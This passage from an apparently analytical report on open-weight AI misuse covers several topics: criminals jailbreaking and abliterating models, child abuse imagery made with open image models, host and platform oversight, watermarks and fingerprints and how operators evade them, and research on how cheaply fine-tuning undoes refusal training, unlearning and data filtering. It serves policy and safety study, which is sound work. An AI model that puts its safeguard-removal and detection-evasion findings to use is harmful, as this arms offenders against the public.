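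The missing records also make it harder to improve the next model. Kapoor and colleagues note that developers of open models generally lack the interaction logs that closed developers use. Without those logs, a company has to learn about safeguard failures from outside researchers or from the criminals' own conversations.

### What investigators have found anyway

The best evidence of open-model misuse concerns image models used to generate child sexual abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds this material and works to get it removed, monitors the forums where offenders exchange it. Its analysts report in *Harm without limits* (2026) that open-source systems "remain the tool of choice" for offenders who generate it. On one dark web forum in December 2025, they found 202 custom models, some of which reproduced the likenesses of identified victims. Casper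 and colleagues also describe modified open-weight image models as the most common tools for this crime.

Citing surveillance, data retention and traceability, offenders on some of these forums advise each other against cloud-based models, and certain forums ban members who try to use them. Hacking cases provide little direct evidence that logging deters anyone, but these offenders say that it deters them. They choose self-hosting because it removes the records that a provider could search, which fits the argument unusually well. Other offenders are less careful, and the foundation finds abuse imagery on ordinary chatbot sites and advertisements for it on the open web.

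The Internet Watch Foundation assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to its report *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443. Open-source video models became much more widely available that year, but the figures do not show how much of the increase came from them. The count also depends on what the public reports and where analysts look, as the foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* explains. Much of the material stays on private devices or encrypted networks, so the true total is probably considerably higher.

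For language models the evidence is thinner and more often second-hand. Transformer's article on Llama collects several early cases. Researchers at Indiana University found hacking tools on the dark web, many of them built on jailbroken versions of Llama 2. The security company CrowdStrike suspected that someone had used Llama 2 in an attack on a North American financial firm. A ransomware hacker said he had used Llama to sort through stolen data, which is useful to a criminal but not very sophisticated.

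GLM-5.2 drew attention because it was much more capable. The UK's AI Security Institute found that it was the strongest open-weight model for hacking at the time of testing, four to seven months behind the best closed models. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that within about a week of its release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak it. Screenshots from the forums showed that some had persuaded the model to explain how to bypass its own restrictions. Others pretended to be protecting a company. Roye Bass, who studies ransomware at Halcyon, said that criminals could now build tools they had previously bought from each other, including ones that generate phishing emails and fraud scripts.

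Those reports show interest and access, but not successful attacks. Baker also said that much of the AI-generated malware and exploit code that researchers had seen in real use was not very good.

But he said this in June, less than three months before GLM-5.3 came out. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude that the model significantly increases what malicious hackers can do. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI also assessed the model and found it highly capable. Fasano and colleagues add that defenders can use the same abilities. Hugging Face had already used GLM-5.2 for defense. After the July break-in, hosted models refused to analyze the attackers' commands, so the company's staff ran the open model themselves.

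By October 6, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, made this point, and Blanco reports that Lambert thinks it weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against an immediate wave of destructive attacks, because victims would probably have noticed one even without knowing which model was used. It is much weaker evidence about quieter uses, such as finding a flaw or sorting stolen files, because the only record of the model's use may be on the attacker's own machine.

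## Who can still see or stop misuse after release

A developer that publishes weights can no longer see how other people use them, but others can still notice misuse. Companies that host the model still receive users' prompts, Hugging Face still decides which models to carry, and banks and network defenders do the same work whichever model a criminal used. A supporter of open release can therefore argue that detection and response move to other parties.

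Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of an April 2024 workshop with GitHub, divides the work of reducing risk among developers, companies that adapt models, hosting services and app makers. To limit nonconsensual sexual images, for example, a developer can screen its training data, a hosting service can remove models made to produce them, an app can take reports from users, and a social network can slow the images' spread. Partnership on AI also warns that with so many parties involved, some responsibilities can go unmet.

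### Third-party hosts and rented machines

A third-party host can do nearly everything to detect and stop misuse that a developer serving its own model can, because it receives the prompts. If people could run dangerous models only through hosts, publishing the weights would reduce detection much less.

The largest models come closest to this because they need so much memory. Even the most compressed version of Amazon's Ergo needs about 750 gigabytes, including working memory. An Nvidia H100 processor holds 80 gigabytes, so that version needs ten, which cost about $250,000. The 16-bit version needs 34, which cost about $850,000. These figures exclude servers and electricity.

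Hobbyists and petty criminals can't afford those sums, but a government or a successful extortionist can. The criminal who used Claude Code for extortion in 2025 sometimes demanded over $500,000 from a single victim, more than the cost of the second machine. Attackers can also rent processors instead of buying machines. At $3 an hour each, ten processors would cost $720 a day.

A cloud company that rents out the servers knows who paid for them and when they ran, but it does not see the prompts, so it mostly has to wait for a complaint. If a victim traces an attack to a rented server, the company can shut it down and give the police the account details, though these may belong to someone whose card or password the attacker stole. The Biden administration proposed requiring American cloud companies to report certain AI work by foreign customers, but the rules never took effect.

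Someone with a small model, like the phisher in the earlier example, doesn't need a host or cloud company to run it. Hosts and cloud companies are therefore better placed to catch misuse that requires a very capable model, but they will be able to catch less of it as small models improve.

Nobody knows what share of open-weight use goes through hosts. Hosts such as Fireworks handle a large volume, but no public total includes self-hosted use. Download counts don't measure it, because one copy may sit unused while another serves a whole company. Even a reliable figure would be a poor guide to misuse, because criminals have the most reason to avoid hosts. Hosts could handle 90% of ordinary use but only a small part of criminal use.

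There is also little public evidence on how often large hosts investigate or ban anyone. Some hosts, such as Amazon with Ergo, keep no records. Others market their lack of safeguards. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports that this service had not yet introduced robust identity checks. Some security companies value such a service for testing defenses, but a host that doesn't know who its customers are will have trouble telling these companies from criminals.

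A ban by one host is also weaker than a ban by a closed developer. A customer banned by Fireworks can find the same weights at another host, perhaps the same day, whereas someone banned from Claude has to get back in under another name or use a different model. Hosts could reduce this problem by sharing information about banned customers, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done with each other, but a single careless host could still serve the people the others had turned away.

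### Distribution platforms

A site such as Hugging Face can see who uploads a model, how the uploader describes it and how many times people download it. It doesn't see how people use the model unless they run it on the site's own servers.

In a November 2026 investigation for Transformer, Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models in July with tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", which mean that someone has removed the safeguards. Abliteration edits a model's weights to remove its ability to refuse. WYSU (2026), a public radio station, reported over 6,000 abliterated models on the site in May, up from about 600 in 2024.

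Tags probably miss many of these models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) had already identified 11,598 uncensored language models a year earlier, 25 of them with more than a million downloads each. One of these, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had over 19 million, but it is a base model that Mistral published without refusal training, so its downloads are poor evidence of criminal demand.

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, break into them or write malicious code. Whether this covers abliterated models, which have had their refusals removed, is debatable. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops the refusal-removal tool Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that the process only "turns a model into an answering machine". Both security testers and thieves may want such a model.

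Some cases look much easier. Stokel-Walker found a GLM-5.3 variant on the site described as "built for offensive cybersecurity". Its creators claimed to have tested it on writing working keyloggers and ransomware. The company had removed another GLM-5.3 variant for advertising much the same thing, and did not answer his questions about why it removed one and not others. Moderation of image models seems lax as well. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a European watchdog's tests in which seven of nine leading image tools on the site would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt. Only 3% of the tools had any moderation.

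Stricter moderation would mainly affect people who rely on others to remove the safeguards. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could do the work themselves, but sees a difference between that and offering the result to everyone. A takedown also leaves existing copies in circulation, as Civitai's did.

A platform can keep better records of who downloads a model. The Swiss model described in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) is on Hugging Face behind a gate that records each user's agreement to an acceptable use policy. The record could help if the police later suspect one of those users. But the model's Apache 2.0 licence allows anyone who passes the gate to publish an ungated copy. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that this licence legally rules out any limits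 on use. By its count, 61.4% of the 500 leading open models have permissive licences of this kind.

When a developer does restrict use, the notice soon disappears from the models that others build on its work. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, examined 2.14 million repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025. They started with 1,916 models that had ethical restrictions and traced their descendants through up to ten steps, such as fine-tuning, compression or merging with another model. The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved every 1.31 steps. On that curve, about 59% show one after one step and 12% after four. By the seventh step, only 9% of models came with enough public information for an auditor to work out which restrictions applied.

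The notice's disappearance matters to a platform that wants to enforce a developer's terms and to an honest company that wants to obey them, but a criminal would ignore the notice anyway. Xu and colleagues compared rules that a platform might adopt. Copying the parent model's licence to each descendant helped only if the platform enforced the rule almost everywhere, partly because some families have no parent with clear terms to copy. Requiring uploaders to declare their terms worked better, even with moderate enforcement. Neither rule would show whether people follow the terms. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, analyzed 1.7 million model licences and concluded that tools for checking this are still urgently needed.

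### Watermarks in the weights

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output that lets a detector recognize the text. In a common scheme for hosted models, a secret key and the preceding words select a "green list" of tokens, and the provider's software makes each of those tokens slightly more likely. A detector with the key then finds more green tokens than chance would produce. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) explains that this scheme fails for open weights because the user controls the software that picks the tokens and can remove the watermarking step.

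The developer therefore has to put the pattern into the weights. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) does this in the model's last layer, a matrix *U* that turns the model's internal state *h* into scores, *Uh*, for every possible next token. The developer adds a second matrix, *W*, and publishes only the sum, *U* + *W*, so a downloaded copy calculates *Uh* + *Wh*. The added term favors one of several green lists, depending on the meaning of the text so far, so paraphrasing is less likely to remove the pattern.

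To test a passage of *T* tokens, the developer runs it through both versions of the model and calculates

score = (1/*T*) × Σ log(*p*<sub>marked</sub> / *p*<sub>original</sub>),

where each *p* is the probability that a version gives to the next token in the passage. A high score means that the watermarked model was more likely to write the text. The developer has to keep the original last layer secret, so it cannot use this method on a model whose weights are already public.

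Bakshi and colleagues tested 200-token passages from two older models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. The detector, set to flag 1% of unmarked text by mistake, caught at least 99% of marked text, and compressing the weights to 4 bits made almost no difference. After another AI model paraphrased the passages, the detector caught 91% of those from Llama and 79% of those from Mistral. Ordinary instruction fine-tuning reduced detection more. The detector still recognized news-style text from the fine-tuned Llama model, but caught only 70% of the model's answers to instructions, which are what most people want from a chatbot.

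A person can also weaken the watermark deliberately. Fine-tuning on web text steadily weakened every watermark that Bakshi and colleagues tried, though theirs lasted longest. Replacing the last layer was much less practical, because the model still wrote very badly after retraining on 800 million tokens. Gloaguen and colleagues tested earlier methods against compression, pruning, merging and fine-tuning, and found that none survived all four. *MarkTune* (2025) reports strong resistance to edits of both the text and the weights, so the methods are improving, but a criminal can try many modifications and needs only one to work.

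False alarms would also limit what a mail company could do with such a detector. Suppose a million emails include 1,000 from a watermarked model. At the 1% setting, the detector would flag nearly all of the 1,000, along with about 10,000 innocent ones. Even at a stricter 0.1% setting, it would flag about as many innocent emails as marked ones. Most of the marked emails might also be harmless, since plenty of people use AI to write to their customers.

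Everyone downloads the same weights, so even a perfect watermark would identify only the model. A developer could use it to learn that its model was being used in phishing campaigns, which would help supply the missing counts of open-model misuse, but not to find out who had sent the emails.

### Fingerprints that identify a model

A fingerprint shows which model someone is running, or which model a modified copy came from. *ForgetMark* (2026) divides fingerprinting methods into those that use features already in the weights and those that implant a secret response. With an implanted fingerprint, the developer trains the model to answer an odd prompt in a particular way, then sends that prompt to a suspect service and checks for that answer. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) describes how the service's operator might evade the test by modifying the model until it no longer gives that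 answer or by blocking prompts that look unnatural.

An investigator who has a model's file can compare its weights with those of known models. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a method that finds high similarity among related models and clearly separates them from unrelated ones, without running them. A platform could use such a method to recognize a banned model uploaded again under another name, and the police could use it to identify a model on a seized computer.

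*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to identify a model by its refusal vectors, the internal patterns associated with declining a request. The fingerprint survives compression, fine-tuning and merging, but it is vulnerable to attacks that break the model's safety training, which are the attacks a misuser is most likely to make. Even a more durable fingerprint could not find a copy running in private, because someone would still have to obtain the file or send the model a prompt to check it.

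### Defenses at the target

A company under attack can respond without knowing who made the attacker's model. Hugging Face, for example, detected the July 2026 break-in itself, using AI. *We Used AI to Catch the First Confirmed AI Agent Breach* (Gil, 2026) reports that the attack began with a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the company's data-processing system and let the attacker run code on one of its servers.

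Ordinary network security works the same way against self-hosted models. A company can fix its software, limit what each account can reach and watch for unusual activity, and these measures stop some attacks whatever model the attacker uses. But they depend on each target's skill and budget, and a small clinic has much less of both than Hugging Face. Each target also sees only the attack on itself. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic could find many targets in one set of records. If the attackers had hosted the model themselves, each target would have had to notice the attack on its own or hear about it from another target.

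Mail providers can block the phisher's messages if the sender looks suspicious, and a bank can hold an unusual payment or freeze the account that receives it. These controls can stop him even though no AI company can. Good AI writing makes checks for clumsy language less effective, but the sender's address, the false login page and the movement of the money sometimes still reveal the fraud. A bank can also stop the payment after the customer has believed the email, which an AI company could not do.

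Makers of synthetic DNA are well placed to notice attempts to make biological weapons. Many of them compare orders with the genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who is buying. Someone who planned the work with a self-hosted model still has to pass that check, unless he finds a supplier that doesn't screen or gets the organism some other way. Design software may also help him disguise a sequence so that it no longer resembles any the supplier checks for. The check also comes late. Anthropic learned of the chikungunya project while the project's scientists were writing a grant application, well before a DNA supplier would have had an order to examine.

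Police can sometimes learn more than an AI company would, because a seized computer may contain the model, the prompts and the results, along with messages to accomplices. But police usually need a suspect before they can seize anything, and a provider can identify one from its logs.

All these defenses depend on somebody being able to notice the crime. If someone generates sexual images of a child at home and shares them with nobody, the child, the platforms and the police may never find out. Many platforms detect abuse imagery by matching files against a list of known images, which doesn't include newly generated ones.

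### The dispute over legal chokepoints

Hosts and platforms could do more than they do now, and governments could require it. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models after developers lose control, but only if they target the right chokepoints. According to Lawfare, the order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 was the first US export control on an AI model rather than on the chips that train it. The order worked because Anthropic ran the models, but a similar order could not have recalled copies of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released the next day.

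US export rules drafted in January 2025 covered the weights of the most powerful closed models but not published weights. *The Open Weight Paradox* says this gap is almost impossible to close, because nobody can meaningfully control published weights and US courts have long protected computer code as speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way.

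MacCarthy (2026) makes the fullest case for acting through platforms and cloud providers in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (Tech Policy Press). He opposes a general ban on open models but wants the government to review them for safety in the same way as closed ones and ban those that fail. He argues that people who wanted a banned model would have to get it from a site like Hugging Face or run it on servers from a company like Amazon, and that US law can reach both. He says a ban would push dangerous models underground, where most companies and ordinary users would not seek them out. He answers the objection that only outlaws would then have these models by arguing that governments ban guns and child abuse imagery despite the same problem.

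His claim that people would *have* to use these companies is too strong, because people can pass weights to each other directly and run a small model at home. He is closer to the truth about a model the size of Ergo, since most people would need to rent machines to run it. Child abuse imagery is a better comparison than guns because, like model weights, it consists of files that anyone can copy. Enforcement has made that material harder to stumble across but has not ended the trade in it. A ban on a model might work about as well, and would work better if it came before the weights were public.

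MacCarthy concedes that foreign companies and data centers are the main weakness, and he proposes cooperation with China. Much may depend on China's own interests. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported in July that Beijing was apparently considering restricting exports of Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, so export restrictions could prevent releases that an American platform rule could only try to contain.

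Opponents doubt that controls would target the right people. Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check every user's identity, which would end open access, and would do little about domestic misuse. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also argues for dropping export controls, but says policymakers should look to the companies that provide access to models. This is closer to MacCarthy's position than it sounds, because those companies include hosts.

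The effect of a rule for hosts would depend on its details. Lawfare reports that the Trump administration was considering an order that would make US companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations responded with a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models. Liability might persuade hosts to screen their customers or to drop the models. If hosts dropped them, some customers would run the same weights themselves or go to a foreign host. That would remove the one place outside the developer where somebody could see the prompts. A requirement to keep records and act on abuse would carry less of this risk, though honest customers would lose some privacy.

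### What other parties can replace

The table compares what remains possible when a third-party host runs an open-weight model and when the user does.

| Function | Third-party host runs it | User runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing requests | Possible if the host keeps records | Lost |
| Noticing the harm | Host, target or police | Target or police, usually later |
| Cutting off the offender | Possible, but other hosts offer the same model | Lost |
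| Warning victims in advance | Possible if the host investigates | Mostly lost |
| Blocking the crime itself | Possible at the host and at the target | Possible at the target |
| Patching safeguards | Host can do it for its customers | Only if the user agrees |
| Withdrawing the model | Each host for its own servers | Lost for existing copies |
| Identifying the offender | Account records and police work | Police work |

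A careful host can give an open-weight model most of the detection and response that a closed model has. But offenders can choose a different host or run the model themselves. If they run it themselves, other parties can still notice and block some of the harm, but they cannot see the requests or take the model away.

Losing detection and response matters less when an attacker has to take more visible steps between the prompt and the harm. A phisher has to send messages and collect money, so other people get several chances to stop him. An attacker who finds an unknown software flaw in private may give his victims almost no warning, and the first outside sign of some biological attacks could be sick people.

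## How far safeguards inside the weights can make up the loss

When a crime gives outsiders little warning, the developer's best remaining chance of preventing it is a model that will not or cannot help. A developer can train a model to refuse, train dangerous knowledge out of it, or keep it from learning that knowledge. Researchers have found that such safeguards last from a few minutes to most of a day of computing on a single processor against someone who has the weights and suitable training data.

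### Unlimited private attempts

Nobody monitors attacks on downloaded weights, so a safeguard inside them has to hold for as long as anyone wants to attack it. On a hosted model, it only has to hold until the provider notices the attacker.

Suppose each attempt to get past a safeguard independently has a 1% chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>. If the provider bans an attacker after 20 attempts, he has an 18% chance of having already succeeded. If he makes 1,000 attempts on his own machine, his chance is above 99.99%. To keep his chance at 18% over 1,000 attempts, the developer would need a safeguard that fails only about 0.02% of the time, a fiftieth as often.

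The hosted figure holds only if the ban works. The man in Bangladesh whom Anthropic kept banning went through 29 accounts. With 20 attempts on each, he would have had 580 attempts and a better than 99% chance of getting past the safeguard at least once. A provider therefore has to keep banned users out or repair the safeguard between attempts.

Real attempts are not independent. An attacker learns from his failures, which improves his chances. On the other hand, if the model never learned a dangerous fact, the thousandth request for it may fail for the same reason as the first. Instead of asking repeatedly, someone with the weights can also alter the model once so that it stops refusing, then give the altered copy to anyone. So the safeguard has to withstand the most skilled person willing to share the result, even if most offenders could not remove it themselves.

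Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, compare safeguards built into model weights to burglar-resistant safes. One common rating certifies that a safe will withstand an expert with ordinary burglary tools for 15 minutes. They use the example to argue that developers should state exactly which attacks a safeguard can resist. But a 15-minute delay is useful mainly because an alarm may bring somebody in that time, and nothing alerts the developer when someone attacks downloaded weights.

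### Refusal training leaves the knowledge in place

Refusal training changes how a model responds to dangerous requests but changes little of what it knows. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured knowledge and willingness to comply separately in Meta's Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They tested knowledge with the biology questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice benchmark that uses harmless questions as a proxy for dangerous expertise. They measured willingness by counting how often each model complied with openly dangerous requests.

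The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of those requests. After fine-tuning on just 51 examples, or after abliteration, they complied with up to 95%. Their accuracy on the biology questions barely changed. Fine-tuning made their answers to harmless trivia questions worse by 10 to 30 percentage points, but abliteration had almost no such effect.

Dombrowski and colleagues estimate how much dangerous help a model would give by multiplying its accuracy by its compliance. They define the safety gap as the increase in this score when the safeguards are removed. Accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. If removing the safeguards raised compliance from 5% to 95% at both sizes, the gap would be about 0.50 for the smallest and 0.77 for the largest. Most of the original models scored below 0.05 regardless of size, so a test with the safeguards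 in place would have shown almost none of the increase in danger with size.

The estimate is rough, because a model that answers multiple-choice questions well may still give poor advice, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which shows the same pattern, is only one more model family. The benchmark also probably overstates what small models know. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the benchmark's biology questions. The smallest Llama's 55% may therefore reflect very little knowledge of biology, in which case the real gap grows faster with model size than these figures suggest.

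Refusal training still stops people who ask once and give up, and it makes accidental misuse less likely. It does little against anyone more determined, since they can download a copy with the refusals removed, as with GLM-5.3.

### Training against simulated attacks

*Unlearning* is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. In one widely used method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), the developer trains the model so that dangerous text produces near-random noise in its internal calculations, while the model processes other text as before. The model then does badly on questions about the dangerous subject. However, a little fine-tuning usually brings the knowledge back, which suggests that RMU mostly disrupts access to the knowledge rather than removing it.

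In 2024 Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make unlearning last by rehearsing the attack during training. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), starts from a model that has already gone through unlearning. The training program makes a copy, fine-tunes it on dangerous material for 64 steps as an attacker might, and measures how much the copy has recovered. It then adjusts the original so that the same attack would recover less, and repeats the cycle 750 times. In simplified form, the program looks for weights θ that minimize

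*a* × average of *L*<sub>danger</sub>(attack(θ)) + *b* × *L*<sub>ordinary</sub>(θ).

The first term is small when the attacked copy's predictions of dangerous text are no better than guesses, and the second is small when the model keeps its ordinary abilities. The constants *a* and *b* set the balance between the two terms.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives the percentage of WMDP questions the models answered correctly. Guessing would score 25%. The figures after attack are averages over all the attacks.

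| Subject | No safeguard | RMU after attack | TAR before attack | TAR after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 64.9 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 46.0 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 42.2 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

RMU lost most of its effect, while TAR kept the model's accuracy close to random guessing but lowered its general knowledge score by about 10.6 percentage points. A version of TAR meant to protect refusals was much less effective. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks still succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 73% for the ordinary model.

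Qi and colleagues then repeated three of the biology attacks on an updated TAR model, using the original code. They ran each attack five times, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the training examples. Some runs failed, as Tamirisa and colleagues had reported. But the best run of each attack raised accuracy above 60%, close to that of a model with no safeguard.

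This is an experimental example of the problem of repeated attempts. An average over attacks is a reasonable measure if the attacker gets one try, but someone with the weights can run the attack five times and keep the best result. Small changes to the training settings made the attack even more reliable.

The safeguard had also damaged the model more than the first tests showed. The model's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 74% to 5%, and it often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. On one test of other kinds of harmful request, the share of harmful answers rose from 22% to 32%. Qi and colleagues credit Tamirisa and colleagues with an early attempt, and accept that such methods may still make attacks harder in some cases.

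Later methods have not solved the problem. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that an attacker can undo current tamper-resistant fine-tuning in minutes with dozens of examples. Some defenses fail even if the attacker doesn't change the weights. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) used such attacks to raise the success rate from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

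### Leaving the knowledge out

*Data filtering* removes hazardous material before training. The argument for it is that an attacker cannot recover knowledge the model never had, and so has to teach the model from the beginning.

To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. Their filter first searched for terms common in writing about biological threats. About 92% of documents did not contain enough of these terms to need further checking. A small classifier could then classify the rest to determine which to remove. Filtering this way took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search caught, including many harmless ones.

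The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but scored no better than chance on biology questions that gave them no list of answers to compare. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on scientific papers related to biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the safeguards added after training, but it didn't give the filtered models the dangerous knowledge they lacked. A company that adapts a filtered model for its own customers is therefore unlikely to add that knowledge by accident.

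Running ten thousand steps costs very little. The forum post *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates the cost at about $200. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate that one such attack takes about ten hours on a single Nvidia H200, or $50, and conclude that undoing the filter would cost less than $100.

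Both figures assume that the attacker already has the right text. O'Brien and colleagues think that getting it may be the main obstacle. The WMDP benchmark's questions and documents cost over $200,000, and a collection of dangerous material would probably be harder to put together, because whoever chose the material would need to know what was correct. This seems right for a lone amateur, but a state weapons program already employs people who can judge this, and anyone who builds such a collection can share it.

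A simpler way around the filter is to put the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, because they could still read and reason about a text containing facts they lacked.

A post-training method called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, did stop the models from using the abstracts. Combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. But every defense failed when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a model and also gave it the abstract.

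O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model can find a dangerous paper by searching the web, a person can find it too, so the model may not add much. That argument is fair for someone who only needs to look up a fact, but weaker for someone who needs help understanding ten papers and working out why an experiment failed. AI agents now routinely search and read documents, so this weakness matters more than when O'Brien and colleagues ran their tests.

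Developers already filter training data to some extent, but outsiders know little about how well they do it. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of Anthropic models. The models' accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities, measured relative to guessing, fell by 33%, a useful reduction that still left the models with much of their knowledge. OpenAI said it filtered the data for its open-weight model, especially for hazardous biosecurity knowledge, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Casper and colleagues say this filtering did not work, citing OpenAI's own malicious fine-tuning study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Results seem to depend heavily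 on the filter's design, but developers rarely publish enough detail to compare designs.

### Stronger filters and what they cost to undo

Removing whole documents is crude, because a dangerous passage may sit in an otherwise harmless article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because their models were too small to have dangerous abilities. They tried to keep the neighboring subject of biology intact.

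The largest model tested had 1.8 billion parameters. After token filtering, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model also scored near chance on two medical exams, while its performance in biology fell only slightly. To restore its medical knowledge, an attacker needed 13 times as much fine-tuning text as for a model treated with the unlearning method RMU.

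Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, made more use of the documents that a filter throws away. While training a model on filtered text, they took one step in the opposite direction after every 50 steps, making the model slightly worse at predicting medical documents. They then fine-tuned the finished model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model would. The table shows how many million tokens this took.

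| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Suppression helped more as the models grew, and at the largest size it multiplied the attacker's work by 20, to 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning. That is still only about 0.01% of the text on which Glarou and Jaggi trained the model, and a small job for anyone who can fine-tune. The measure may understate the protection somewhat, because even after the largest model had caught up at predicting medical papers, it remained worse at medical exam questions than a model with document filtering alone.

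The two experiments measure different things, so these numbers can't be compared directly with the much larger 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. Glarou and Jaggi's attacker only has to match a small model's ability to predict medical papers, whereas O'Brien and colleagues wanted a larger model to answer specialist questions. Neither experiment shows how much training a model would need before it could really help someone make a weapon, which a developer needs to know before release.

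Maiwald and colleagues, some of them from the UK AI Security Institute, tested filtering on protein language models, where it might matter most. These models learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins much as chatbots learn from text. Scientists use them to predict the effects of mutations, and somebody might use them to help design a dangerous virus. Developers usually publish the models' weights, and some already leave viruses out of the training data.

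Maiwald and colleagues trained such models, with up to 3 billion parameters, both with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering made the larger models clearly worse at viral proteins and hardly affected their performance on other proteins, although much of the loss came from a single family, the retroviruses. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored the lost performance. At 3 billion parameters, this took 12 to 20 hours on an Nvidia H100 and cost $47 to $79. The sequences came from a public database, so an attacker would not face the shortage of data that might stop him in O'Brien and colleagues' case.

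Undoing a filter takes more computing in larger models, but researchers disagree about how fast the amount rises with size. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of their original training. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite for predicting protein sequences. However, they gave every model the same amount of training data, whereas Rathi and Radford gave larger models more. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* treats this question as crucial to the whole approach. The published experiments with filtering stop at around 7 billion parameters, and Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion. If the computing needed grew only in proportion to size, undoing a filter on a model like Ergo would cost perhaps $10,000 to $30,000, which an extortion gang could easily afford.

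### Keeping dangerous knowledge in a removable part

A filtered model is less useful to honest specialists. Virologists developing a vaccine need much of the knowledge that a filter removes, and training a second, unfiltered model for them would nearly double the cost.

The method in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) avoids the second training run by giving each sensitive subject its own small module inside the model. Training on virology data always updates the virology module but updates the shared part of the model only some of the time, so most virology-specific knowledge ends up in the module. The developer can later delete the module and keep the rest.

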